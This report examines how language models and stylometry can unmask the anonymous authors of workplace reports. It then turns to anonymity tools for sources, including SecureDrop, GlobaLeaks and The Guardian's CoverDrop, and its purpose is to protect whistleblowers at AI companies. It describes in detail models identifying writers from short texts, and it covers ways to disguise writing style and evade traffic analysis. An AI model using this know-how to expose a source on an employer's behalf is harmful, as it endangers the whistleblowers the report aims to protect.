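Increasing the number of candidates had surprisingly little effect. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000, and the researchers roughly projected 45% for a million. A company with 3,000 employees would be near the low end of this range.

It also matters whether the right person is on the list at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision that takes this into account:

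Precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the probability that the real author is on the list. If the author is on the list, T is the chance that the method names them and W is the chance that it names someone else. F is the chance that it names somebody when the author is not on the list. Suppose T is 50%, and W and F are both 5%. Precision is then 91% if π is 100%, 83% if π is 50%, and 50% if π is 10%. If a company searches only its own staff when the source was a contractor, the method will sometimes give a confident answer that names the wrong person.

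A cautious method can partly make up for this by proposing fewer matches. Lermen and colleagues estimated that when only one person in 10,000 had a match, their method could still identify about 9% of the people who had one, at 90% precision.

### Style and subject on a short list

An employer who has already narrowed down the suspects has an easier task than someone searching a whole forum for an author. Two studies from 2026 tested identification from short lists of candidates. One used writing style together with a language model, while the other excluded style as far as possible.

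*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested how well a language model could judge whether a known journalist had written a news article. The model used stylometric figures for the articles, such as average sentence length and the share of words used only once. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.827 when it looked for one journalist, 0.595 for three and 0.363 for ten. In each test, half the articles were by other people.

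These results required up to 500 earlier articles per journalist. With ten articles, the score for a single target was 0.674, not far above the 0.5 scored by a method with no useful signal. Adding articles beyond about 300 helped little. Style was fairly good for checking one suspect, but when the agent had to find its own candidates in a database of journalists, its first choice was right only 7.8% of the time.

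In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (August 2026), Gloire and Mitra tested whether models could identify a scientific paper's author despite double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. They gave the models only the paper's title and abstract and five possible authors. The best model chose correctly 69% of the time when the other four candidates were unrelated researchers, but only 42% of the time when all five worked on similar topics. The drop suggests that the model mostly recognised research interests, and Gloire and Mitra interpret it the same way.

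Twenty graduate researchers chose correctly 11% of the time on the same task. Random guessing would have given 20%, so the model's twofold advantage over chance is a better measure of its ability than its fourfold advantage over the graduate researchers. The result still matters for a team of AI researchers, because colleagues who all work on safety testing may each keep returning to a different subject, such as cyberattacks or deception.

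### Kelsey Piper's test

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, and asked who had written it. Claude named her, while ChatGPT guessed the commentator Matt Yglesias and Google's Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. According to The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper had turned off the features that store information about the user, and a friend got the same answer on another computer.

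Piper acknowledged that a draft column by a well-known columnist is an easy case. But Claude also recognised her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to recognise her from that.

Others repeated the test on themselves. The blog post *Claude knows who you are* (2026) reports that Claude reliably identified its author, a self-described minor internet personality. The Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle tried the opening of an unpublished science-fiction novel, and Claude needed 1,132 words to identify her, according to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026). The *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* lists several more such reports, including one on Anthropic's later Fable model.

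Not every attempt worked. Claude kept giving one of Piper's readers the names of other writers, many of which the reader then noticed in their saved preferences. After the reader deleted these, Claude repeatedly named Piper. Some people found that the model recognised them only when the topic made the answer obvious. Users of the next version, Opus 4.8, reported that it refused more often and guessed less accurately.

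Piper also tested passages by friends who had published little under their own names, and Claude did not identify them. But when given one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it guessed two other members of the channel, one of them Piper. She concluded that friends pick up each other's habits. A reader suggested instead that the model had learned to associate this guessing game with Piper and so guessed people in her circle first.

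Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* called the results anecdotal, and a reader there pointed out that the subject of a text often revealed who wrote it. Techdirt also recalled that an older method, computerised stylometry, had recently given unsatisfactory results when John Carreyrou of The New York Times was looking for the inventor of Bitcoin, who wrote under the name Satoshi Nakamoto. Carreyrou then examined vocabulary, spelling and hyphens by hand, and named the computer scientist Adam Back, who denies being Nakamoto.

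### A larger test with one text

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, December 2026) reports a much larger version of Piper's experiment. The researchers mainly used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people had written for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 one review at a time, with no web access, list of names or writing samples. It named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

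Two of the doubts about Piper's test do not apply here, because the model could not have memorised the reviews and the researchers kept account details out of their requests. They also tested how well a different model, Opus 5.5, could identify authors from the topic alone, using 34 recent papers on language processing. Given five keywords, the model named one of a paper's authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% with the full text. The topic therefore explains much of the model's success, but the rest of the text adds to it.

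The model probably identified people because its training data included a lot of their public writing. Desai and colleagues asked it to rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It named the right reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and for none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it named the account behind 69% of comments by users with over 500 posts in a forum that year, but 2% of those by users with none.

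Fable 5.2 also did better on longer stories, naming the right author for about 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though each group contained only about 30 stories. Refusals offered little protection, because even the Claude models, which refused most often, did so for fewer than 2% of texts.

The researchers then gave Fable 5.2 a list of 3,672 ICML reviewers for a sample of 2,000 reviews. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 76%, although the list omitted some of the real reviewers, so the highest possible score was 84%. A staff directory would help an employer in the same way.

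### What an employer could learn

An employer has a short list of suspects and perhaps years of emails and chat messages from each. But the anonymous report may be only a page long and written in a careful, formal style that the source never uses at work. None of these experiments compared a report of wrongdoing with its author's workplace messages, so the accuracy of that comparison is unknown.

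The control group in Wang and colleagues' study is probably the closest match for identification by style alone. The program compared essays of about 580 words with earlier writing on other subjects. It picked the right author 49% of the time with five candidates, 37% with ten and 30% with 20. If its mistakes with ten candidates were spread evenly over the other nine, the person it named would be about five times as likely as any one of the others to be the author. That matches the weaker of the two ratios in the earlier invented example.

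An employer's larger collection of writing should make an author easier to identify, as it did in the journalist experiment, but the shift from casual work messages to a formal report should make it harder. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that style varies with topic and genre, and even with whether a person types in a browser or a word processor. Their participants supplied formal writing, which is closer to a report than casual work messages are.

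Research staff at AI companies face a further risk because many publish papers or post online. The results for ICML reviewers, a similar group, suggest that an employer might identify a well-known researcher without giving a model any private messages. A colleague who has published nothing is much less likely to be identified from what a model remembers. Desai and colleagues saw this difference in a smaller set of reviews, where two models named the two most senior contributors 66% and 71% of the time, and the other four 23% and 14% of the time.

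The same difference could lead an employer to accuse the wrong person. If a little-known engineer writes a report, a model may name a teammate who blogs, much as one named Piper as the author of her friend's messages. Teammates also write about the same subject, which removes part of the signal that Gloire and Mitra measured.

Workplace messages also contain facts and opinions, so an employer could use the four-stage method to look for employees who had complained in chat about the test described in the report. OpenAI's leak tool reportedly performs a similar search on news articles. This use is also untested on workplace data, but it would not depend on the source writing in the same style in chat and in the report.

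A model's explanation for naming an author should not make an investigator more confident in the identification. Piper thought Claude's reasons for naming her were often nonsense that it produced after the guess. Desai and colleagues checked factual claims in several other models' explanations and found evidence for about 96% of the claims. Both observations can be correct, because a true statement about a suspect may have had nothing to do with the model's choice.

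### Disguising style by hand or by translation

Wang and colleagues tested three ways to hide a writing style. Some participants tried to change how they wrote, and others imitated the novelist Cormac McCarthy. The researchers also used Google's software to translate the control group's essays into another language and back into English (round-trip translation).

| Share of essays attributed correctly | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
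|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| No disguise | 49% | 37% | 30% |
| Trying to write differently | 29% | 14% | 4% |
| Imitating McCarthy | 35% | 22% | Not tested |
| Translation through Japanese | 35% | 24% | 20% |
| Translation through German | 39% | 27% | 23% |

Simply trying to write differently worked best, whereas imitation had worked best in the original experiment. The groups were small, with 17 imitators and 27 people who tried to write differently, and some people may be much better at disguising their writing than others. The program was also trained only on undisguised writing. An investigator who expects a disguise might look for habits that writers forget to change.

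Translation requires no skill, but it can preserve the kind of oddity that identifies a writer. One participant's misspelling "optomistic" came back from German unchanged. In another essay, a drywall installer became "drywall and T-bar information". Correcting the spelling first would help with both problems. The researchers used translation software from 2019 or later and suggested testing newer language models for the same job.

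### Rewriting by a language model

Language models tend to make different people's writing more alike. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured this by having three models rewrite personal texts averaging 244 words. The rewrites moved towards a similar style, whichever model produced them.

Whether rewriting hides an author depends on the instructions. In Zhang and Zhang's test with one target, an ordinary paraphrase reduced the agent's score only from 0.827 to 0.762. A rewrite that followed the agent's own list of revealing habits reduced it to 0.561, close to chance. The test favoured the disguise, because the rewrite was designed to defeat the same agent that then tried to identify the author. A source will not usually know what method the employer uses.

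Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide each author's style while keeping the meaning, then asked Argon and Opus 5.5 to name the authors. For a set of private peer reviews, rewriting reduced the share whose authors each model could identify from about 41% to 15%. For Reddit comments, the better model's share fell only from 17% to 10%. Neither model was as good at identifying authors as Fable 5.2, so the risk that remains after rewriting may be higher with the strongest models.

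*Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) studied a closed list of students, which resembles a company's list of staff. Rewriting lowered the risk of identification there as well, but on one set of texts the methods that hid authors best also preserved less of their style. That loss is a drawback for a teacher studying how students write, but not for a source, although a report that looks machine-written may be harder to believe.

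Anyone who pastes a draft into ChatGPT or a translation website sends the original text to the provider's servers, where logs may connect it with an account, an internet address and a time. For someone who works at an AI company, the provider may be their employer. An OpenAI employee who asks ChatGPT to disguise who wrote a complaint about OpenAI sends the company both the original complaint and the request to disguise it.

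The software used to access a model can also give it the user's personal details. In an early run by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, quoted the account holder's email address when it identified that person's writing. Wang and colleagues consider online translation an unacceptable risk for a whistleblower whose opponent closely monitors internet traffic. Running a translator or language model offline on a personal computer keeps the text on that computer. However, Desai and colleagues used one of Google's most capable models for their rewrites, and a smaller model on a laptop may do worse.

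### Invisible characters

*StegoStylo* (Dilworth, 2026) proposes hiding an author's style by inserting zero-width characters into words, so that a program counting uses of "the", for example, may not recognise the word. Dilworth reports that altering at least 33% of the words seems to be enough to hide the author.

That figure comes from one nine-word sentence. Dilworth used software that scores how likely a candidate is to have written a text, from 0 to 1. The score was 0.91 with two altered words and 0.22 with three, then rose to 0.30 with four. In another test in the same paper, a wrong author scored higher than the real one even for an undisguised text, 0.84 against 0.51. A low score for a disguised text is therefore weak evidence that the disguise works.

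Later work on the same tool has similar limits. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) adds lookalike letters and suggests altering about 37.5% of words. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) found that inserting characters was the most effective of the tool's four techniques and translation the least, but it tested them on a single text from a small collection.

The method's more basic weakness is that it leaves the visible wording unchanged, so an investigator can find the hidden characters, delete them and analyse the original style. A journalist who retypes a report to remove an employer's hidden marks would also remove the source's disguise.

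### Having the recipient rewrite the report

Another person can do the rewriting. In 2014 Almishari and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to rewrite other people's texts. According to Wang and colleagues, the rewritten texts hid their authors better than round-trip translation did and also kept the meaning better. A journalist does something similar when paraphrasing a source's message in an article. A regulator could likewise use its own words to question a company, without handing over the report.

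The employer then has only the recipient's style to analyse, and the source needs no special software. But the recipient still has the original, which a court or a thief could obtain. The source must also trust the recipient not to quote a distinctive phrase.

A faithful paraphrase, whether by a person or by software, keeps the facts that can identify an author. In Desai and colleagues' study, one review described its writer as "primarily a wellbeing researcher", and Fable 5.2 named the person from that detail, a specialist argument and British spelling. A paraphrase could change the spelling but would keep the profession and the argument. Similarly, if a report says that its author raised the problem with the head of testing in March, the head of testing will probably remember who it was, however thoroughly someone rewords the sentence.

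## SecureDrop

SecureDrop is free software that news organisations use to receive documents and messages from anonymous sources and to reply to them. It is designed to minimise metadata about the contact, so that neither the newsroom nor a phone or email company has a record that identifies the source. It does not remove traces from an employer's access logs or disguise the source's writing style.

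### From DeadDrop to SecureDrop

Kevin Poulsen, an editor at Wired, had the idea for SecureDrop. According to the Tow Center's *A Brief History of the SecureDrop Project*, he had noticed that WikiLeaks once had a usable way for sources to send it files, while journalists had nothing similar. He wanted a system inside the newsroom, without a middleman like WikiLeaks. He approached Aaron Swartz, a programmer and information activist, who wrote the software and called it DeadDrop. *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (Myers, 2025) dates Swartz's first code to 2011, though the project's documentation gives 2012.

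Swartz died in January 2013. The New Yorker launched the first working version that May under the name Strongbox, and in October the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US nonprofit, took over the project and renamed it SecureDrop. The foundation maintains it with a small full-time team and volunteers. More than 60 major news organisations use SecureDrop, including The New York Times, The Washington Post and ProPublica, according to the Tor Project's *SecureDrop*.

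Myers, an engineer on the team, calls its task the "first-contact problem". A political insider who knows reporters can meet one for coffee without attracting attention. An engineer who has never spoken to a reporter has to find one, and both the search and the first message may leave records. In January 2013 Edward Snowden, writing anonymously, had to ask the technologist Micah Lee for help reaching the film-maker Laura Poitras because he could not find her encryption key. Pyrgiotis and Weber, in *You received a leak, now what?*, use this exchange to show how much effort it once took a source to contact a journalist.

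### Reaching the newsroom

Suppose an employee of an AI company wants to send a newspaper a suppressed test report. The employee's first trace is a visit to the ordinary web page where the newspaper publishes its SecureDrop address. Website encryption hides which page somebody reads but usually not the name of the site. Pyrgiotis and Weber therefore advise newsrooms to put the instructions at an address like newsroom.org/tips rather than tips.newsroom.org, because an internet provider could read the word "tips" in the second one. They also advise newsrooms not to log visits to the page.

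SecureDrop runs as an onion service, which has an address ending in ".onion" and can be reached only through Tor. When somebody uses Tor to visit an ordinary website, the last relay passes the traffic out to the open internet. Traffic to an onion service stays inside the Tor network all the way to the server, and the source and the server each hide their location behind their own chain of relays. The server therefore never receives the source's internet address. The onion address is derived from the server's public key, so the browser can check that it has reached the right server. This check doesn't help if the source started with a false address, which a powerful attacker could supply by forging the newspaper's web page.

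The source's internet provider, or the employer if the source is on the office network, can see that somebody is using Tor. According to SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, either might also work out from the sizes of uploads and downloads that the person is using SecureDrop, though research suggests this is very difficult. An attacker able to watch all internet traffic would have a better chance of detecting this and might link the source to a particular newsroom.

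### The codename and the upload

SecureDrop asks for no name, email address or phone number. It gives the source a codename of seven random words, which serves as both username and password. Each word comes from a list of about 7,000, so there are roughly 8 × 10²⁶ possible codenames (about 89 bits). A codename is as hard to guess as 15 random letters and digits, but much easier to remember.

The source should memorise the codename and destroy any written copy. Anyone who finds the copy can log in, read any replies the source has not deleted, and write to the journalist as the source. The codename also shows that its owner visited the site, though not that they sent anything.

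The source now uploads the test report. Tor encrypts it on the way, but it reaches the newsroom's server in readable form. The server then encrypts it with the newsroom's public key and saves only the encrypted version to disk. The private key that opens the file is on another computer.

SecureDrop's documentation states that the application does not record the source's internet address, browser or operating system. The server keeps the date and time of each source's latest message but not of earlier ones. If police seized the server while it was switched off, they would find encrypted files and few clues to who sent them. An attacker who had secretly taken control of the running server could read codenames and messages as they arrived. Readable text may also remain in the server's memory for up to 24 hours.

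For three years, until the flaw was discovered in 2017, SecureDrop's installer failed to check the digital signatures on three pieces of supporting software. Someone who knew exactly when a newsroom was installing SecureDrop, and could tamper with its connection during those few seconds, could have planted malicious code. The Intercept thought it highly unlikely that this had happened to its server, but replaced the hardware and all the encryption keys anyway. An intruder could have read messages and documents but not learned sources' internet addresses, because the server never had them.

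### Reading and replying

In the original design, the journalist downloads the encrypted file on a computer running Tails, an operating system that starts from a USB stick and is designed to leave no traces on the computer. The journalist then carries the file on another USB stick or a disc to a laptop that holds the private key and never connects to the internet. There the journalist can decrypt the report, remove its metadata and print it.

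The isolation protects the source as well as the newsroom. An employer could plant a document that contacts the company's server when somebody opens it, which would reveal that a newspaper had it. On a laptop with no network connection, the document cannot send that signal. But someone who seizes the laptop while it is on and unlocked gets the private key and any documents stored there.

The newer SecureDrop Workstation does the same job on one laptop. It runs Qubes OS, an operating system that divides a computer into separate virtual machines, so a malicious file opened in one should not affect the others. The Workstation left its pilot stage in 2024. In 2026 the foundation released SecureDrop Inbox, a rewritten application for reading and answering messages on the Workstation.

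A journalist who has a question for the source leaves a reply on the server. SecureDrop has no phone number or email address for the source, so it can't alert them. They have to return through Tor and enter their codename to check for replies. The server decrypts replies before displaying them, so an attacker who controls the server can read them too.

After receiving a report, a journalist may expose the source by showing a copy to the employer, as happened to Winner. Pyrgiotis and Weber describe a New Zealand case in which an investigator interviewed more than 40 people about a leaked Ministry of Education budget report, including people who had opened it online, received it by email or printed it. Radio New Zealand refused to disclose the format or version its reporter had seen. The inquiry cost $20,000 and did not find the source.

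### Why the server stays in the newsroom

Because the server handles readable messages, its location matters. If a cloud company hosted it, a government could order the company to hand over data and forbid it from telling the newspaper. If the server is in the newspaper's own office, the authorities have to serve the order on the newspaper, which can challenge it in court before handing anything over.

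The recommended hardware for SecureDrop, which includes two servers, a firewall and an isolated computer, costs $2,200 to $2,400. The newsroom also needs a systems administrator who knows Linux, and should allow at least a week for setup and testing. Small newsrooms, and those in countries with weak protection against searches, may benefit little from SecureDrop.

*The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026), written by a team from the foundation and ETH Zurich, describes a replacement intended to make it safe to host the server in other locations. The new protocol adds end-to-end encryption between the source's browser and the journalist's device, which the present SecureDrop lacks. A cloud company that received a secret order could then hand over only encrypted messages.

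### Fetching a message without revealing whose it is

Besides encrypting messages, SecureDrop has to solve the harder problem of delivering them without showing who is receiving what and without storing anything on the source's computer.

The developers first built a prototype using Signal's protocol, which many journalists already use. Signal changes its keys as a conversation goes on, so each phone has to store the latest ones. But Tor Browser deletes everything when the user closes it, and the developers want it to, because stored keys would be evidence that the source had used SecureDrop. A source who returns a week later has only the codename, so everything else has to be derived from it.

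The server could store each source's keys, encrypted under the codename. Anyone watching the server would then see a new record appear and conclude that the newspaper had a new source. One more record would attract no attention on a service with millions of users, but Myers points out that a SecureDrop may get only one or two users a day.

Another option was to let every visitor download all the encrypted messages and try to decrypt each one. Only the intended recipient would succeed, and the server would need no accounts. But any visitor could then count the messages and notice when people were conversing. An intelligence agency could also save a copy every day and wait for a quantum computer powerful enough to decrypt the messages.

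The new protocol therefore gives visitors small encrypted clues instead of the messages. Every visitor gets the same number, for example 500. If a message is waiting for a visitor, their key opens one of the clues, which contains what they need to download the message. A visitor with no messages cannot open any of the clues. The server makes new clues for every request, so comparing today's clues with yesterday's does not show whether a message has arrived.

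Clues with these properties can be built from Diffie–Hellman key agreement, a standard method for two people to derive a shared secret from public values. The method uses a number g in a mathematical group where computing gʳ from r is easy but recovering r from gʳ is impractical.

1. The recipient keeps a secret number r and gives senders gʳ.
2. The sender picks a random x and leaves two values with the message, gˣ and (gʳ)ˣ.
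3. When anyone asks for clues, the server picks a new random y for each message. It raises both values to the power y, which gives gˣʸ and gʳˣʸ. It uses the second as a key to encrypt the message's number, then sends the visitor gˣʸ and the encrypted number.
4. The recipient raises gˣʸ to the power r, which gives the same key, gʳˣʸ, and decrypts the message's number.

Another visitor does not know r, so they cannot compute the key. Since y changes every time, two clues for the same message look unrelated. The server can add random dummies to bring the total to 500. It does all this without knowing r, and it cannot identify the recipient from the two values left with the message.

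Journalists do not need to be anonymous, so the newspaper can publish their keys. Sources can include their own keys in their first message, so nobody has to look up a source's key beforehand.

### Deniability and the proofs

Berra and colleagues also give the protocol "message-level deniability". If sources signed their messages digitally, anyone who later obtained a journalist's files could prove which key had signed each message. With deniable messages, the journalist can be confident that a message comes from the same source as earlier ones but cannot prove it to anyone else, typically because the journalist could have produced an identical message alone. Deniability matters most in court, because an employer can dismiss somebody without such proof.

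The team used Tamarin, a program for checking protocols, to search for any way of intercepting, altering or replaying messages that would violate a stated guarantee, in a simplified model where nobody can break the encryption itself. They also used a game-based proof, which defines a contest for the attacker, such as telling two possible recipients apart, and shows that anyone who could win it could also break one of the underlying encryption methods. The encryption combines a conventional method with one meant to withstand quantum computers, so an attacker would have to break both.

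These proofs apply to the design, so the code could still contain mistakes, and an infected laptop would still expose what the source types. Berra and colleagues also measured the protocol's speed and found it practical in a web browser, which had been in doubt because each visit involves trying hundreds of clues.

### Checking the code that the browser runs

End-to-end encryption in a browser would require the source to run JavaScript code from the same server that the encryption is supposed to guard against. A compromised server could send code that copies each message before encrypting it. It could also send that code to only one visitor, which would make the attack hard to notice. SecureDrop currently avoids this risk by asking sources to turn JavaScript off.

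The foundation is developing a browser extension called WEBCAT to solve this. The developers of a web application sign a list of its expected contents and record the list in a public log. Before the browser runs any code, the extension checks it against the list and blocks the page if they differ. As the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *WEBCAT* explains, visitors can then know that they are all getting the same code. An expert can inspect that code once for everyone, which partly provides the "verifiably anonymous process" that AI company employees asked for in 2024.

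The extension cannot detect flaws in the approved code. In the Firefox add-on store, the foundation labels the extension experimental and warns that it may not yet provide the intended security. The store page showed 32 users at one point.

| Who is looking | Present SecureDrop | New protocol with WEBCAT |
|---|---|---|
| Office network or internet provider | Can see Tor use | Can see Tor use |
| Someone controlling the server | Can read codenames, messages and replies | Has only encrypted messages |
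| Hosting company | None, because the newsroom hosts it | Has only encrypted messages |
| Employer with access logs | Can see who opened the document | Can see who opened the document |

Sources cannot rely on the right-hand column yet. The foundation announced the protocol in 2024 and planned to start building it into SecureDrop in 2026. When auditors examined the journalists' software in February 2026, the server still encrypted messages the old way.

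### The 2026 audit

The German security company X41 D-Sec tested SecureDrop Inbox and the Workstation in February 2026. Femmer and Sesterhenn (2026), in *Code Audit of SecureDrop Electron Application*, reported one medium-severity vulnerability, three low-severity ones, and 26 further points with no direct effect on security. They judged the system's security good for its size and complexity.

The medium-severity vulnerability involved the virtual machine that connects the Workstation to the server. An attacker who controlled it could replace a source's public key with their own. The attacker could then read the journalist's next reply and either pass it on to the source, so that neither side noticed, or impersonate the source. Femmer and Sesterhenn thought it would be very difficult to take over that machine. The foundation left the fix for a later version and noted in *Security audit of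 new SecureDrop Inbox completed* that the vulnerability would not let an attacker recover what sources had submitted.

Several of the minor points matter more to a source than their rating suggests. All the journalists at a newsroom share one private key and can read every source's messages. A thief who steals an unlocked laptop from one office may be able to read submissions sent to all the others. A single dishonest journalist could also copy everything, including files that contain an employer's hidden marks. The foundation replied that these weaknesses, like the encryption on the server, come from SecureDrop's basic architecture, and that the new protocol is meant to fix them.

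Femmer and Sesterhenn also questioned the assumption that everyone involved acts in good faith. An administrator, perhaps under threat, could install software that records messages, and few journalists would have the skill to notice. The auditors recommended requiring two people for such work. The foundation has promised only to consider this when it updates its threat model.

The audit did not cover the server or the website that sources use. Femmer and Sesterhenn said a break-in would do the most damage on the server and recommended auditing it too. SecureDrop's previous audit, by 7ASecurity (2024), found one medium-severity and two low-severity vulnerabilities, all of which the foundation fixed in version 2.10.0.

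### When Tor use gives the source away

In December 2013 a Harvard student emailed a false bomb threat to get out of a final exam. He used Tor and a disposable email service, so the emails could be traced only as far as the Tor network. But according to the FBI's sworn statement, Harvard determined that he had used Tor on the university's wireless network in the hours before the emails arrived. Agents questioned him the same day, and he confessed.

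Tor hid what he was doing, but the university could see that he was using it. Presumably few other people on campus were using it that morning, so he could be found without anyone breaking Tor. The evidence against him was circumstantial until he confessed, since other people may have been using Tor for innocent reasons.

An AI company could make the same comparison with better data. Suppose that 15 of its 3,000 employees used Tor on the office network in the week before a story appeared, and that 60 had opened the document behind it. If using Tor and opening the document were unrelated, the expected number of people who did both would be 0.3 (60 × 15 / 3,000). A source who did both would probably be the only one. In this case, using Tor at the office would have done the source more harm than good.

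SecureDrop's threat model includes the danger that a powerful attacker may compare who has read about SecureDrop with who has used Tor. To counter this, developers Pyrgiotis and Weber advise sources never to use a work device or the company's network, and to connect from a place they have no association with, such as a café or library. If sources do this, the employer has only the list of 60. Tor also offers unlisted entry points, called bridges, which make Tor use harder to detect, though not impossible. Some bridges also disguise the traffic as something else.

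### Slow replies and the move to Signal

Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *CoverDrop White Paper*, interviewed five editors and reporters at The Guardian, who described SecureDrop as a lot of work to coordinate across the newsroom. Most reporters there cannot open it themselves, so a small technical team relays messages and replies, which causes long delays. The sample is small, and the interviewers were designing a different system for The Guardian, one that hides real messages among dummy ones. They regard the two systems as complementary because theirs cannot carry documents.

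People involved with SecureDrop largely agree that it is inconvenient. Myers calls it "clunky", and Pyrgiotis, who works at the foundation, and Weber write that handling submissions with two laptops and four USB sticks takes a lot of time. The foundation has responded with the single-laptop Workstation and the new Inbox. Myers also defends some of the slowness, arguing that a simple system with few users is easier to maintain and harder to attack, and does not need to be fast.

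Delay can put the source at risk, because each return visit requires another Tor connection that somebody might notice. It also encourages journalists to move the conversation elsewhere. Journalists at The Guardian often ask SecureDrop sources to switch to Signal, which is much quicker but requires a phone number to register. Signal stores that number, the date the account was created and the date it last connected.

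The journalist's own devices may hold far more. In January 2026 the FBI searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter whose Signal contacts included at least 1,169 current and former federal employees. Pyrgiotis and Weber write that agents failed to get into her iPhone but got into her MacBook, where they photographed Signal conversations and attachments. They could see the names and pictures her sources used on Signal. A search of a SecureDrop laptop might also reveal what sources had written, but it would not reveal a phone number or contact name unless the source had given one.

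### GlobaLeaks and the use of such systems for AI

SecureDrop is made for newsrooms. GlobaLeaks, free software that began in Italy in 2011, is for any organisation that wants to receive reports, including companies, public authorities and charities. The source fills in a questionnaire and gets a 16-digit receipt that works much like SecureDrop's codename. An organisation can run GlobaLeaks on one ordinary server and let people reach it through Tor, a normal browser or both. This makes it cheaper and easier to use than SecureDrop. However, a source who uses a normal browser reveals their internet address to the server and has to trust the organisation not to keep it.

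No AI company or AI regulator is publicly known to run SecureDrop. The closest equivalent among AI safety organisations is the Tor-based tool of Third Opinion, a service for AI company insiders. A source at an AI company can also use the SecureDrop of a newspaper that covers the industry.

SecureDrop would make little sense as an AI company's reporting channel for its own staff. Its protections depend on the host organisation wanting to keep sources anonymous and resisting demands to identify them. The company's administrators would control the server, which gives access to every message, and the company could compare those messages with access logs and writing samples it already has. A regulator would be a better host, since it normally has no reason to want the source's name except to check the report. Its staff would still need to check the inbox often, because a warning about an upcoming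 model release is of little use if nobody reads it until after the release.

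## The Guardian's Secure Messaging

Secure Messaging is a feature of The Guardian's mobile news app that lets readers write to the newspaper's journalists. Every copy of the app sends dummy messages, and a real message replaces one of them. Someone watching a phone's internet connection therefore can't tell whether the phone's owner is contacting a reporter or reading the news. The underlying system, CoverDrop, came from researchers at the University of Cambridge. The Guardian first deployed it in April 2025 and launched it publicly that June.

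### The first message

Sources often first contact a newsroom by email, phone or text message and switch to something safer later, according to *CoverDrop*, a post by the researchers on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper. By then a phone company or email provider has a record of the contact. The employer may have one too if the source used a work computer, as Winner did.

For *CoverDrop*, Ahmed-Rengers, Vasile and colleagues (2022) reviewed the contact pages of 24 news outlets. Only 12 offered any encrypted way to get in touch, and only three of those linked to it from their home page. The researchers also held two workshops with British news organisations in 2019, where one journalist said that people sometimes become whistleblowers gradually, as they get angrier about something. Someone who has not yet decided to leak anything has little reason to install special software. If they switch to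 a more secure channel later, an observer may infer from the switch that the conversation has become important.

SecureDrop avoids an insecure first message, but journalists at the workshops said its delays had made some anxious sources give up. Tor can also make a source stand out, as the Harvard bomb-threat case showed. The researchers therefore looked for an app that many people already had for another reason, and chose the news app.

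### How a message reaches the journalist

Suppose an employee of an AI company opens the Guardian app on a personal phone and writes that nine of the company's 14 safety tests failed. Hugenroth and colleagues describe what happens next:

1. The app compresses the text and pads it to a fixed size, which usually leaves room for about 800 characters, or roughly 130 words. It adds a public key that it has created for this source, then encrypts everything with the chosen journalist's public key.
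2. It encrypts the result again with the public key of the CoverNode, a server on the newspaper's own premises. The message then replaces the first dummy in a queue on the phone.
3. After the employee leaves the app, it waits for a random time, typically about ten minutes on average, and sends the first two messages in the queue. Every other copy of the app does the same after each visit, usually with two dummies.
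4. The CoverNode removes the outer layer of encryption, which reveals whether each message is real. It discards the dummies and shuffles the real messages.
5. It publishes the real messages in a batch called a dead drop, adding new dummies so that every batch is the same size.
6. Each journalist's app downloads every batch and tries to decrypt all the messages in it. It can open only those meant for that journalist.

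The dummy messages, called cover traffic, have the same length as real messages, leave the phone at the same times and look equally random, so an observer cannot tell them apart. In an illustrative calculation by Hugenroth and colleagues, 50 to 100 real messages an hour arrive among 85,000 to 850,000 in total, so at most about one message in 1,700 is real.

The shuffling, or mixing, prevents an observer from matching a message entering the CoverNode with one leaving it. If the CoverNode forwarded each real message immediately, the timing would reveal the sender. With the example settings, the CoverNode publishes a batch of 500 messages once 500,000 have arrived, or after an hour if at least 100,000 have arrived.

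An attacker might try to defeat the mixing by flooding the server with their own messages, so that the only other message in a batch must be the target's. The CoverNode makes this harder by encrypting each message again before publishing it, so the attacker can't recognise their own messages in the batch.

### How the reply returns

The journalist's app encrypts a reply with the source's public key and sends it to the CoverNode, which publishes replies in separate, smaller batches. Every copy of the news app downloads these batches, even if its user has never used Secure Messaging. When the source enters a passphrase, the phone tries to decrypt each reply in the batches it has stored.

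SecureDrop's developers rejected a similar approach partly because visitors could count the messages and notice when people were conversing. CoverDrop prevents this by keeping the batches the same size whether or not they contain real replies.

The app checks for new batches when it starts, but at most once every 24 hours. The server deletes batches after 14 days, so a source who does not open the app during that time can miss a reply. Messages also disappear from the conversation on the source's phone after two weeks.

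Tobitt (2026) reports in *Guardian source messaging tech bringing in ‘much higher quality’ of tips* that messages can take up to an hour to arrive. That fits the time the CoverNode takes to collect a batch. Unless The Guardian has changed the daily limit on downloads, a reply may not appear on the source's phone until the next day.

### What a seized phone reveals

Someone who takes a phone should not be able to tell whether its owner has used Secure Messaging. When a reader first starts the app, it creates an encrypted file and locks it with a random passphrase that nobody knows. A source who sets up an account gets a file of the same size with a passphrase they know. The app updates the file's modification time every time it starts, for both sources and ordinary readers.

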